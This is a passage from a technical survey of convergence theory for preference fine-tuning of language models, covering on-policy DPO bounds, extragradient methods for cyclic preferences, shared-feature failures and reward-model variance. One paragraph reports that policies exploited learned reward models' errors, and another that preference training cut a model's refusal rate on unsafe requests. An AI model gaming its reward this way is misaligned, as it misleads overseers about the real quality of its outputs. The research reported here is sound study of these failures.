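### The batch-size condition

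The theorem turns this recursion into a rate. Choose a factor $s<1$ by which the distance should shrink in each round, and let $q$ be the allowed probability of failure over $N$ rounds. The batch must be large enough that

$$\xi=\frac{52\,e^{4\beta R}\,d}{\lambda\,s^2\,n}\,\log\frac{9\beta RNn}{q}\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{C(R)},$$

where $\lesssim$ hides a constant. The final policy then satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_N\,\|\,\pi^*)\;\le\;\|\theta_N-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\max\Bigl\{\frac{e^2}{\beta^2}\,\xi,\;R^2s^{2N}\Bigr\}.$$

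The term with $s^{2N}$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The other term is a floor that depends on the batch size but no longer on the coverage of the reference policy. Further rounds cannot lower this floor, because each round discards the old data. The theorem also assumes that $C(r)$ does not grow too irregularly with $r$.

For comparison, Kim and colleagues prove a lower bound for every method that learns only from pairs drawn from the reference policy. It is a statement about information, so DPO's convex loss does not help. With rewards of moderate size ($\beta$ of order $1/R$), the number of pairs needed to bring the parameters within $\varepsilon$ of the target is, leaving out constants and most logarithms:

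| Source of pairs | Pairs needed | With $C(R)=10{,}000$, $R=10$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy only | at least $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ | 1,000,000 |
| Latest policy in each round | $\max\{R^2/\varepsilon^2,\;C(R)\log(R/\varepsilon)\}$ | 46,000 |

Poor coverage increases the amount of data offline learning needs at every level of accuracy, whereas it adds only a roughly fixed amount to what on-policy learning needs. The lower bound is for a worst case, in which the reference policy is badly matched to a nearly uniform target.

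The theorem is not practical for planning a training run because its constants are too large. With 100 features, $\lambda=1/100$, $\beta R=1$, $s=1/2$, ten rounds and a 1 percent chance of failure, the condition requires about 46 trillion pairs per round for $C(R)=10{,}000$, even with the hidden constant set to 1. The theorem supports the claim that on-policy pairs are asymptotically better, but it does not establish a particular reduction in the number of pairs needed.

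On-policy sampling does not remove the need to find good responses either. The size of the first batch must be at least of order $C(R)$, which can be exponential in $R$. Kim and colleagues suggest collecting more pairs early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end for precision. They prove that the batches in between can shrink geometrically if coverage improves fast enough as the policy approaches the target.

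The theorem is compatible with the warning by Huang and colleagues that online DPO with a fixed reference is prone to coverage collapse, because the two results assume different amounts of optimisation. Kim and colleagues minimise the loss fully in every round, and the loss is strongly convex for their policies, so the path to the minimum does not affect the result. If training instead takes one gradient step per batch, sampling reintroduces the factor $\pi(a)$, and the probability of rare responses again grows slowly.

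### A sampler designed in advance

Kim and colleagues can also avoid the dependence on coverage by choosing some of the pairs in advance. They use G-optimal design, a method from experimental statistics that picks a sampling distribution to minimise the largest uncertainty about any single response. The algorithm draws from an equal mixture of this fixed distribution and the current policy. Two rounds are enough, with batches of order

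$$\frac{dR^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac1q,$$

where $\varepsilon$ now measures the error only in directions in which the target's features vary.

For a tabular policy the designed distribution is uniform, so the method has the same practical problem as Shi and colleagues' samplers, in that it has to cover responses no sensible model would produce. Computing this distribution also means solving an optimisation problem for every prompt.

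Kim and colleagues disagree with Huang and colleagues about resetting the reference policy. Kim and colleagues consider the reset a flaw in REBEL, the method behind Rebel-OnPolicy, because the policy ends up giving only the highest-reward response and no longer reproduces the raters' preferences. Their target is $\pi^*$, so the original reference has to stay in the loss. Which view is right depends on whether the KL penalty is part of the goal or only a way to stabilise training.

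### Preferences that no reward explains

All the results so far assume that raters' comparisons reflect an underlying reward. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, point out that this assumption can fail for a population even when each person is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A reward that matched these majorities would have to satisfy $r(A)>r(B)>r(C)>r(A)$, which is impossible.

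When pairs are sampled uniformly, DPO learns nothing from these raters. Each response wins against one rival exactly as often as it loses to the other, so the gradient at the reference policy is zero. If the reference policy answers A 80 percent of the time and B and C 10 percent each, DPO keeps those probabilities, although a policy that always answers C would beat the reference in 62 percent of comparisons.

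Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as a game between two policies and look for its Nash equilibrium, a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. In the cycle, this policy gives each response a third of the time.

A natural way to train for this game is self-play, in which the reward for each response $y$ is its win rate $w_\pi(y)$ against the policy itself. Each update adds $\eta\,w_\pi(y)$ to the logit of $y$, as in natural policy gradient. If A, B and C start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their win rates are 0.517, 0.45 and 0.533, so C gains. Once C is common, B gains because it beats C, and then A gains because it beats B.

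The policy circles the equilibrium forever and never settles. With very small steps, the logarithm of each probability changes at a rate proportional to the response's win rate minus one half. The three win rates always sum to 3/2, since against any given opponent they are 1/2, 2/3 and 1/3. The sum of the logarithms therefore stays constant, as does the product of the three probabilities. That product starts at 0.03, and it would have to rise to $1/27\approx0.037$ for the policy to reach the equilibrium.

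Each finite step lowers the product and moves the policy further from the equilibrium. Near the equilibrium with $\eta=1$, one lap takes about 65 steps and increases the distance by about 35 percent. With suitably small steps, the average of all past policies converges, and Zhou and colleagues list several methods whose guarantees cover only this average. For language models, the average is a poor substitute for a single policy that converges, because using it means storing and running many copies of the model.

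### Looking one step ahead

A KL penalty for both players pulls the policy inwards, but a weak penalty may not outweigh the outward drift. EGPO corrects the direction of the step. It first computes a look-ahead policy, with logits

$$\theta^{\text{look}}=(1-\eta\beta)\,\theta_t+\eta\beta\,\theta^{\text{ref}}+\eta\,w_{\pi_t},$$

and then returns to $\theta_t$ and takes the actual step using win rates against the look-ahead policy:

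$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta\beta)\,\theta_t+\eta\beta\,\theta^{\text{ref}}+\eta\,w_{\pi^{\text{look}}}.$$

The plain step follows the tangent of the circle, so it ends outside the circle. The EGPO step also starts from the current position but uses the tangent direction from further along the circle, which has turned inwards and brings the policy closer to the centre. In the cycle with a uniform reference, $\beta=0.001$ and $\eta=1/(\beta+3)$, the plain step increases the squared distance from the equilibrium by about 0.04 percent, while the EGPO step reduces it by about 0.17 percent.

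For any preferences and any $\eta\le1/(\beta+3)$, Zhou and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\,\|\,\pi_T)\;\le\;(1-\eta\beta)^T\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\,\|\,\pi_0)+\frac{4\nu^2\log(3K)}{\beta},$$

where $\pi^*_\beta$ is the equilibrium of the penalised game and $\nu$ is now the scale of the noise in the estimated win rates. This is a last-iterate guarantee, so it holds for the final policy. At the largest allowed learning rate, reducing the first term by a factor of ten takes about 70 steps at $\beta=0.1$ and about 6,900 at $\beta=0.001$.

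Noise in the estimated win rates leaves the convergence rate unchanged but adds a floor to the error. For 1,000 responses and $\beta=0.1$, keeping this floor below 0.01 takes about 8,000 comparisons for each response, twice per update. If each win rate is estimated separately, that is about 16 million comparisons per update.

EGPO can also approach the equilibrium of the unpenalised game. With exact win rates, a uniform reference and $\beta=\varepsilon/(4\log K)$, it takes about $1/\varepsilon$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, to reach a final policy that no rival beats more than a fraction $1/2+\varepsilon/2$ of the time. According to Zhou and colleagues' comparison, earlier self-play methods need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps and guarantee this only for the average policy. Magnetic preference optimisation also has a linear last-iterate guarantee for the penalised game, but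 it requires a learning rate of order $\beta$, so its number of steps grows like $1/\beta^2$, compared with $1/\beta$ for EGPO.

Many of these competing methods solve an inner optimisation problem at every step, and in practice they only approximate the solution with a few gradient steps. EGPO avoids the inner problem. For tabular policies, each of its two half-steps equals one gradient step on a squared loss, a variant of identity preference optimisation (IPO). The loss fits the difference between two responses' log-ratios to the difference between their win rates, divided by $\beta$. The pairs are again sampled uniformly, so this exact correspondence depends on the same impractical sampler as Shi and colleagues' results. Zhou and colleagues note that their convergence rate is only linear, and ask whether a better sampler could make it quadratic, as in DPO.

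### Policy gradients from comparisons alone

DPO relies on an exact formula for the penalised optimum, which is not available in multi-step problems with random transitions. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) introduces ZPG, which instead estimates the policy gradient from comparisons. ZPG moves the parameters a short distance in a random direction, and raters compare responses from the original and shifted policies. It converts the share of votes into a reward difference by inverting the link function, the rule that turns reward differences into preference probabilities. Dividing by the distance gives the slope in that direction, and averaging over many directions gives an estimate of the gradient.

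For $d$ parameters, $H$ steps per episode, $T$ updates, $N$ directions per update and $M$ votes on each comparison, the rate of convergence to a stationary policy is of order

$$\frac{Hd}{T}+\frac{d^2\sqrt{\log M}}{\sqrt M}+\frac{Hd\sqrt d}{\sqrt N}.$$

The middle term is below 1 only if $M$ exceeds $d^4$. With 1,000 parameters, that is more than a trillion votes per comparison.

Recovering reward differences from preference probabilities also requires knowing the link function. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer one response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward difference is $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$. If the true probability is instead one half plus half the reward difference, the difference is only 0.2. DPO assumes the Bradley-Terry model, so in this case it roughly doubles the reward difference, which has about the same effect as halving $\beta$.

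*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2026) does not require a known link function, as long as the function is smooth and strictly increasing, treats the two sides symmetrically and has a positive slope at zero. The method uses only the direction of the majority vote. The parameters move towards the shifted policy if most votes favour it, and the opposite way otherwise.

A short random shift $v$ improves the policy when $\nabla J\cdot v>0$, so knowing only whether the shifted policy is better is enough to estimate the gradient's direction. If the votes are always correct, $\operatorname{sign}(\nabla J\cdot v)\,v$ averages to a vector in the direction of the gradient, whose length does not depend on the gradient's size.

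However, votes on single responses can favour the policy with the lower average reward. Suppose one policy always gets a reward of 0.55, while another gets 0.6 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. The second has the lower average, 0.54, but wins 90 percent of comparisons if raters reliably notice small differences. Sign-SZPO therefore asks raters to compare the average quality of two batches of $D$ responses. Policies whose average rewards differ by less than about $H/\sqrt D$ may still be impossible to tell apart.

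With $N$ votes per update and the best choice of shift length, the expected size of the gradient after $T$ updates is of order

$$\sqrt d\,\left(\sqrt{\frac HT}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma'(0)}\,N^{1/4}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_D}\right),$$

up to logarithms, where $\varepsilon_D$ is the smallest difference that batches of $D$ reliably reveal. Reducing the voting error tenfold takes 10,000 times as many votes. The bound applies to a policy picked at random from the whole course of training.

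As with exact gradients, a nearly stationary policy can be far from optimal. If the policy in the three-response example gives the second-best response 99.9 percent of the time and splits the rest evenly, the gradient's length is about 0.0005, while the suboptimality gap is 0.2. A shift of length 1 then typically changes the expected reward by about 0.0005. Under the Bradley-Terry model, about 15 million votes are needed before the expected majority of votes is as large as its random variation.

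Sign-SZPO also assumes that raters respond to an underlying reward, so it offers no guarantee for cyclic preferences. EGPO allows any pattern of preferences, but its guarantees hold only for tabular policies.

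## From a table of responses to a language model

Most of the theorems so far assume a short list of responses with independent logits, one prompt, known mean rewards and plain gradient steps. None of these assumptions holds for a language model. Some of the results still hold without them, but others depend on them completely.

### The number of responses

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 200-token responses is

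$$50{,}000^{200}\approx 6\times10^{939}.$$

The bound $5K^2/t$ for a uniform start is useless at this size, and so are the uniform samplers in the DPO theorems. The natural gradient's bound is still usable in theory because it depends on $\log K$, which is only about 2,164. With learning rate 1, it guarantees a suboptimality gap below 0.01 after about 217,000 steps, but each step requires the reward of every response.

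Bounds that depend on coverage carry over better to language models. A model may give each correct wording a probability of $10^{-100}$ and still answer correctly a fifth of the time, which makes its coverage coefficient 5. The guarantees for best-of-$N$ sampling and for resetting the reference policy depend on this coefficient.

The table itself is a poor model of learning at this scale. Suppose a prompt has $n$ equally likely correct wordings with reward 1 and $m$ equally likely wrong ones with reward 0, and let $p$ be the total probability of a correct answer. Under the exact gradient with very small steps, $p$ rises at the rate

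$$p^2(1-p)^2\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right).$$

With $10^{100}$ wordings of each kind, training would never make meaningful progress. Sampling doesn't help, because the policy would almost never draw the same wording twice. Language models learn from a few thousand samples because an update on one correct answer also makes similar answers more probable. An arm of the bandit is therefore better thought of as a group of responses whose probabilities rise and fall together during training, and whether real responses form such groups depends on the model.

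### When shared features make the gradient fail

The simplest model of this sharing is the log-linear policy, or linear softmax, whose logits $\theta\cdot\phi(y)$ depend on fixed features $\phi(y)$. One exact gradient step changes the logit of response $a$ by

$$\eta\sum_b \bigl(\phi(a)\cdot\phi(b)\bigr)\,\pi(b)\,\bigl(r(b)-J\bigr).$$

In a table, $\phi(a)\cdot\phi(b)$ is 1 when $a=b$ and 0 otherwise, which gives the earlier formula. When responses share features, an update that favours one response also raises the logits of responses with similar features and lowers the logits of responses whose features have a negative dot product with its own.

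This can permanently prevent training from reaching the best response. The features and rewards below come from a counterexample in *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025). The last two columns give the logit changes in one exact step with learning rate 1.

| Response | Features | Reward | Starting probability | Change, independent logits | Change, shared features |
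|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | (0, −1) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.007 | −0.065 |
| Second-best | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.120 | 0.005 |
| Worst | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.495 | −0.127 | −0.055 |

The second-best response is common and better than average, so it has a large positive weight in the gradient. Its features point away from those of the best response, so the best response's logit falls even faster than the worst response's.

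The best response never recovers. Call the three probabilities $p$, $q$ and $b$. The best response loses ground to the worst whenever

$$1.1\,\frac pb+2\,\frac pq<0.1,$$

and the left-hand side starts at 0.063. Under this condition the best response also loses ground to the second-best, so both ratios fall and the condition still holds at the next step. This is true at any learning rate. With small steps, training ends at the second-best response.

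The features can represent every policy over these three responses, and the rewards are linear in the features up to a constant, as the guarantees for resetting the reference policy require. Without a penalty, the ordinary gradient still fails, though this depends on the starting policy. From equal probabilities, the best response gains on both of the others at every step.

With other features, no starting point leads to the best response. Lin and colleagues give an example with three responses, in which the best one's features are the midpoint of the other two's. Its logit is then always the average of theirs, so its probability can never exceed one third.

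### Which features are safe

Theorists used to judge features by their approximation error, the distance between the rewards and the best linear fit to them. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*, show that this is the wrong measure. They take four responses with rewards 9, 8, 7 and 6 and, from best to worst, features (0, −2), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 0). Swapping the features of two responses hardly changes the error but does change where training ends:

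| Arrangement | Approximation error | Can logits follow the reward order? | Ordinary gradient ends at | Natural gradient ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 14.23 | Yes | 9 | 9 |
| Second and third swapped | 14.32 | No | 8 | 9 |
| First and second swapped | 14.56 | Yes | 9 | 8 |

In this setting, the natural gradient method fits the rewards by least squares and adds the fitted weights to the parameters at every step. Mei and colleagues show that it reaches the best response from every start if and only if the fitted rewards rank that response first, regardless of how they order the others. Convergence is then linear.

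For the ordinary gradient, they claimed that two conditions are enough. Some choice of parameters must put the logits in the same order as the rewards, and each response's feature vector must have a larger inner product with itself than with any other response's. The counterexample above satisfies both conditions, so the claim is false. Lin and colleagues, who include several authors of the original paper, report the error and give a stronger condition. For any response $i$ that is better than both $j$ and $k$, they require

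$$\bigl(\phi(i)-\phi(j)\bigr)\cdot\bigl(\phi(a^*)-\phi(k)\bigr)\ \ge\ 0,$$

with strict inequality if $i$ is the best response $a^*$ or if $j=k$. In other words, favouring a better response over a worse one must not push the best response down relative to another poor one. In the counterexample, the product for the second-best and worst responses is −0.2.

Lin and colleagues prove that, under this condition and if all mean rewards differ, training with sampled gradients converges almost surely to the best response at any constant learning rate. This extends the result of *Small steps no more* beyond the tabular case, though neither result limits how long convergence takes.

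The condition is hard to satisfy. For 1,000 responses, it consists of about 333 million inequalities. Independent logits satisfy most of them only with equality, so a slight overlap between features in the wrong direction violates the condition. For three responses, whenever a product like the one above is negative, training fails from some starting point. For more responses, the condition is sufficient, but nobody has shown that it is necessary. It therefore gives little reason to expect training to succeed for a language model, whose features also change during training.

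### Why DPO can lower the preferred response

Shared features have a similar effect on compared pairs. In a table, a small DPO step on one pair always makes the winner more probable. In a log-linear policy, the step moves the parameters along $\phi(y_w)-\phi(y_l)$, and the logarithm of the winner's probability changes in proportion to

$$\bigl(\phi(y_w)-\bar\phi\bigr)\cdot\bigl(\phi(y_w)-\phi(y_l)\bigr),$$

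where $\bar\phi$ is the policy's average feature vector. This product can be negative.

Suppose the winner has features (1, 0), the loser (1, −1) and a third response (−1, 2), with starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Training on the single pair moves the parameters along (0, 1), which leaves the winner's logit unchanged, lowers the loser's and raises the third response's twice as fast. With $\beta=1$, the DPO loss falls throughout, but by the time the policy's implied preference for the winner over the loser reaches 88 percent, the winner's probability has fallen to 0.08 and the third response's has risen to 0.91.

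Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, published in 2024. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make it much more likely to answer "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over others, its refusal rate dropped from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. They traced the effect to pairs whose responses have similar internal representations, and found that removing such pairs from the data reduces it.

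Convexity of the DPO loss does not prevent this problem, because the loss in the example is convex in the parameters. The loss measures only the difference between winner and loser, so if the dataset never compares either with the third response, the probability of that response can rise. The earlier guarantees avoid the problem because their samplers cover all responses, or at least every direction in feature space.

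### One token at a time

A language model applies a softmax at every token, not once over whole responses. Both constructions can represent the same probabilities, but their gradients differ. Suppose each unfinished response $s$ has its own logits for the next token $v$. The gradient for one of these logits is

$$P(s)\,\pi(v\mid s)\,\bigl(Q(s,v)-V(s)\bigr),$$

where $P(s)$ is the probability of reaching $s$, $Q(s,v)$ is the average reward of the completions after adding $v$, and $V(s)$ is the average over all completions of $s$. The first token of an excellent response therefore loses probability if most of the model's other completions of that token are bad.

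For example, let the first token be A or B, followed by one of ten second tokens. After A, one second token gives a reward of 1 and the other nine give 0. After B, all ten give 0.8. Each of the 20 responses starts with probability 0.05. A softmax over whole responses is safe from such a uniform start, and one step with learning rate 1 raises the probability of the best response to 0.051. With a softmax at each token, the same step makes B more likely, because the average reward is 0.8 after B and 0.1 after A, and the probability of the best response falls to 0.043.

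A keeps losing probability until the policy has learned to follow it with the right token more than 80 percent of the time. As A becomes rarer, the policy also has fewer chances to learn what should follow it. With ten continuations and very small steps, the probability of A falls from one half to about one in 1.3 million before it recovers. With 100 continuations it falls to about $10^{-70}$, and with four only to 3 percent.

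Token-by-token training can therefore stall even from a uniform start, which cannot happen in the bandit model. The example resembles the chains of delays that Li and colleagues constructed for multi-step problems. It also suggests that the risk is small for a pretrained model that usually continues a good opening well, since such a model has little to relearn. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* predicts that coverage collapse will persist in more complex models, but proves this only for the table.

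### Prompts on which all samples score alike

In a table, the length of the gradient is at most the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's samples. A similar bound holds for real language models, as Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. For a prompt $x$ and responses of $L$ tokens,

$$\|\nabla J(x)\|\ \le\ 6\,L\,\gamma\,\bigl(\text{standard deviation of the reward}\bigr)^{2/3},$$

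where $\gamma$ measures how strongly the parameters can affect the logits. A model that fails a prompt in the same way every time thus gets almost no gradient from it, however poor its average reward. The same is true of PPO at the start of each batch.

The bound is loose. For 200 tokens and $\gamma=1$, it falls below 1 only when the standard deviation is less than about 0.00002. The evidence for its practical importance comes from experiments.

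Razin and colleagues trained the small models GPT-2 and T5-base with PPO on seven text-generation datasets and estimated each prompt's reward spread from ten samples. In three datasets, many prompts had low rewards and almost no spread. In two of these, the initial spread correlated with how much PPO changed a prompt's average reward, at 0.48 for NarrativeQA and 0.46 for ToTTo. For supervised training on example answers, the correlations were only 0.05 and 0.16. On IMDB, where few prompts had both low rewards and little spread, the correlation was 0.72 for both methods.

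These correlations could also reflect poor exploration, because a model that never samples a good answer cannot learn from it. Razin and colleagues therefore used classification tasks with few enough answers to compute exact gradients. Reward training still made almost no progress in a reasonable time on examples with little initial spread, while supervised training solved them quickly.

Rescaling the steps doesn't solve the problem. Language-model training usually relies on Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so late steps need not shrink as they do in plain gradient ascent and the $1/t$ rate need not apply. But Adam rescales the combined gradient of a batch, in which prompts with little spread still contribute little. On NarrativeQA, PPO reached a training reward of 0.10 with its default settings and did no better with a higher learning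 rate, a higher sampling temperature or an entropy bonus. With supervised training first, it reached 0.54. Supervised training on only 1 percent of the labelled prompts, for 40 percent of the steps, preserved 96 percent of the final reward.

GRPO rescales rewards separately for each prompt, but it learns nothing from a group in which all rewards are equal. A short supervised phase helps because it makes the model more likely to sample better answers. Razin and colleagues used small models and did not test rewards learned from human feedback, so their numbers may not transfer to larger systems.

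### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Preference fine-tuning usually replaces the true mean reward with the score of a reward model. Developers tend to judge reward models by accuracy, the share of response pairs that the model ranks correctly. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the differences between scores, which the gradient depends on. If a reward model scores the three responses in the earlier example 0.501, 0.5 and 0.499 instead of 1, 0.8 and 0, it ranks them perfectly, but every component of the gradient is over 300 times smaller.

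Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

$$\bigl(\text{average variance of the reward model's scores}\bigr)^{-1/3}.$$

The result holds for token-by-token policies trained with exact gradients and very small steps. Dividing the reward variance by 1,000 raises the minimum training time only tenfold, so the theorem guarantees only a modest slowdown. For tabular policies, the paper proves a sharper contrast, in which training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while training with an almost completely inaccurate one improves the true reward quickly.

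To test this, they trained the language model Pythia-2.8B with RLOO on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true reward. They compared five reward models trained on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and existing ones, plus a version of the true reward with the same ranking but smaller differences. All scores were on a common scale.

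| Reward used for training | Variance under the initial policy | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66% |
| Trained only on existing responses | 0.314 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True ranking, reduced differences | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the version with reduced differences raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs, training on one learned reward model raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. The variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward functions, one of which Razin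 and colleagues designed to be accurate but slow.

Accuracy matters more as training continues. Under the learned reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall, because the policy exploited the reward models' errors. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score but not in the true reward. The best reward model also depended on the language model being trained, because variance depends on both.

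### Does training lose correct answers?

The closest measurable counterpart to coverage is pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, pass@$k$ is $1-(1-p)^k$. Measuring pass@$k$ at large $k$ shows whether the model can still solve problems that it rarely gets right.

Most pass@$k$ studies use right-or-wrong rewards, which rule out coverage collapse on a single prompt under exact gradients. But if several prompts share parameters, training can still lower the success probability on some of them. Suppose training raises the success probability on an easy problem from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers it on a hard one from 0.05 to 0.01:

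| Average over the two problems | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.275 | 0.455 |
| Pass@64 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Coverage coefficient | 11 | 51 |

Average reward improves while coverage gets much worse. Sampling noise can also lower the success probability on a hard problem.

Yue, Chen and colleagues reported this pattern in 2025, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*. On tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models scored higher than their base models at small $k$ but lower at large $k$. Six training algorithms gave similar results. Yue and colleagues conclude that training mostly makes the model more likely to give answers it could already produce.

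ProRL reached a different conclusion the same year. After much longer training on a wider range of tasks, with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference policy, the trained model beat its base model across many values of $k$. It also solved some problems on which the base model failed on every attempt. This fits the theory of reference resets, but the recipe changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether the resets were responsible.

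Some of the disagreement may come from the measure. A model that guesses a numerical answer correctly once in a hundred tries has a pass@256 of 92 percent without being able to solve the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, also from 2025, Wen, Liu and colleagues therefore count an answer only if its reasoning is also correct. Trained models kept their advantage at large $k$ by this measure.

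These studies use right-or-wrong rewards, so they are weak evidence for coverage collapse as the bandit theorem describes it. But they support the more general point that average reward can rise while the model loses answers it used to find.

### What the base model has to provide

Even if training mostly amplifies what a model can already produce, a better algorithm might find good responses that the base model almost never gives. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) studies the limits of this idea for log-linear policies, with algorithms that can access the base model only by sampling from it.

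They separate the amount of reward feedback an algorithm needs from its running time. An algorithm can learn from little feedback without good coverage, because shared features let it infer the rewards of responses it has never tried. But the running time of any algorithm in their framework is at least of the order of the base model's coverage coefficient, which they define relative to the target policy. Even if the algorithm knows what a good response would look like, it still has to draw samples until it finds one.

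Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to this limit. It draws many responses from the base model, selects a small, varied set for feedback, and still draws extra samples when it answers. They also prove that methods that only update the parameters, then answer with a single ordinary draw from the trained policy, cannot match this guarantee in polynomial time.

Exploring token by token can reduce the running time, under further assumptions about what the features can represent, because it then depends on coverage of individual tokens rather than whole responses. If the base model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.9, it produces the whole answer only about once in 1.4 billion draws, even though each token is easy to sample.

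## What simulations can and cannot show

Most of the convergence papers include experiments. These range from bandits with three responses to language models with billions of parameters, and they support quite different claims.

A bandit simulation can satisfy a theorem's assumptions exactly. If a run violates a proved bound, either the proof or the program contains an error. A simulation can also measure constants that a theorem bounds only loosely, and suggest results that nobody has proved. But it provides no evidence that a language model meets the assumptions.

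Other experiments train a real language model and use a reward model in place of human raters. Often the same reward model also scores the result. These experiments test whether a method still helps with shared parameters, sampled responses and practical optimisers. A bad result would be evidence against using the method, but it wouldn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem's assumptions don't hold in these experiments.

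Neither kind of experiment can show that people prefer the trained model, because that requires human judgements. These are expensive to collect because on-policy methods need new labels whenever the policy changes. People did not label or compare the responses in any of the language-model experiments in this section.

### Stuck runs and missing seeds

*Small steps no more* tests its convergence theorem on the four-response example described earlier, whose mean rewards are 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4. It uses ten independent runs per learning rate, each with a different random seed. At large learning rates, some runs have long plateaus, which the paper does not explain.

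The likely cause, as described earlier, is that a single early draw can make the best response almost impossible to draw. With a uniform start, a learning rate of 1,000 and no noise in the rewards, drawing the second-best response first lowers the best response's probability to about $e^{-50}$. Drawing a response with a negative reward practically eliminates that response. Each run therefore gets stuck on whichever of the two positive-reward responses it draws first, which is the second-best one in half of all runs.

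Because the theorem sets no time limit, no finite simulation could confirm or refute it. A simulation can estimate how often runs stall within a given number of steps, but ten seeds are few for this purpose. If none of ten runs stalls, the true share of stalling runs could still be as high as 26 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. With three seeds, it could be as high as 63 percent.

### Reading a slope

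Papers usually check a $1/t$ rate on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes. The slope between two points is

$$\frac{\log(\delta_2/\delta_1)}{\log(t_2/t_1)},$$

where $\delta$ is the suboptimality gap and $t$ the number of steps. If the gap shrinks tenfold while the number of steps grows tenfold, the slope is −1, as a $1/t$ rate predicts. Linear convergence bends downwards ever more steeply on such a plot. It gives a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic.

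The slope can mislead if the run is short. One simulation in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* has 100 responses. The best has reward 1 and starts with probability 0.9, the others all have reward 0.1, and the learning rate is 0.095. The gap starts at 0.09 and approximately follows

$$\delta_t\approx\frac{1}{0.095\,t+1/0.09},$$

so the slope is about $-t/(t+117)$. That is −0.46 after 100 steps, −0.90 after 1,000 and −0.99 after 10,000. Someone who stopped at 100 steps would report a rate close to $1/\sqrt t$. A stall has a slope near zero for as long as it lasts, even if the same run later converges like $1/t$.

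The paper compares different values of $S$, the number of gradient steps between refreshes of the samples, in this setting. The curves mostly overlap. In another setting, with rewards of 0.6 for the other responses, a starting probability of 0.7 and a learning rate of 1, runs with larger $S$ lag at first and then catch up. The theorem predicts both results. The slow first phase it describes appears only when the product of the learning rate, $S$ and the initial gap exceeds 1, which means $S$ above 117 in the first setting and above 8 in the second.

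These tests are easier than their 100 responses suggest. The 99 suboptimal responses have equal rewards and equal starting probabilities, so their probabilities stay equal throughout, and the policy behaves as if it had two options. The simulations are good evidence for the final convergence rate, but they cannot reveal a stall because no second-best response can become more likely than the rest.

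### Problems built to stall

To study stalls, the same paper assigns a reward of 1 to the best response, 0.7 to the second-best and 0.3 to all others, and tests this setup with 10 and with 100 responses. The best response starts with probability 0.01 when there are 10 responses and 0.001 when there are 100. With 10 responses, the second-best starts at about 0.05 and each poor one at about 0.12. On-policy training quickly lowers the gap to 0.3, the loss from always giving the second-best response, and the gap stays there. With $S=512$, the gap falls steadily to nearly zero.

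The simulation confirms that the plateau exists. It also shows that a moderate $S$ is enough, which the proof does not show. The proof's choice of $S$ can be as large as a million steps per stage. But the simulation cannot measure how long the plateau lasts. By a small-step estimate, on-policy training with ten responses would need roughly 60 million steps to escape, and with 100 responses no computer could finish the run.

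The theorem is about how the escape time grows as the best response's starting probability $x$ shrinks. With three responses, the time should grow at least like $1/x^2$, which is short enough to simulate. One could start from several values of $x$, plot the escape times against $x$ on logarithmic axes and look for a slope of −2 or steeper. The paper includes a three-response problem, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.89, but follows it from a single starting policy, so the plot shows the detour that on-policy training takes but not how it lengthens as $x$ shrinks.

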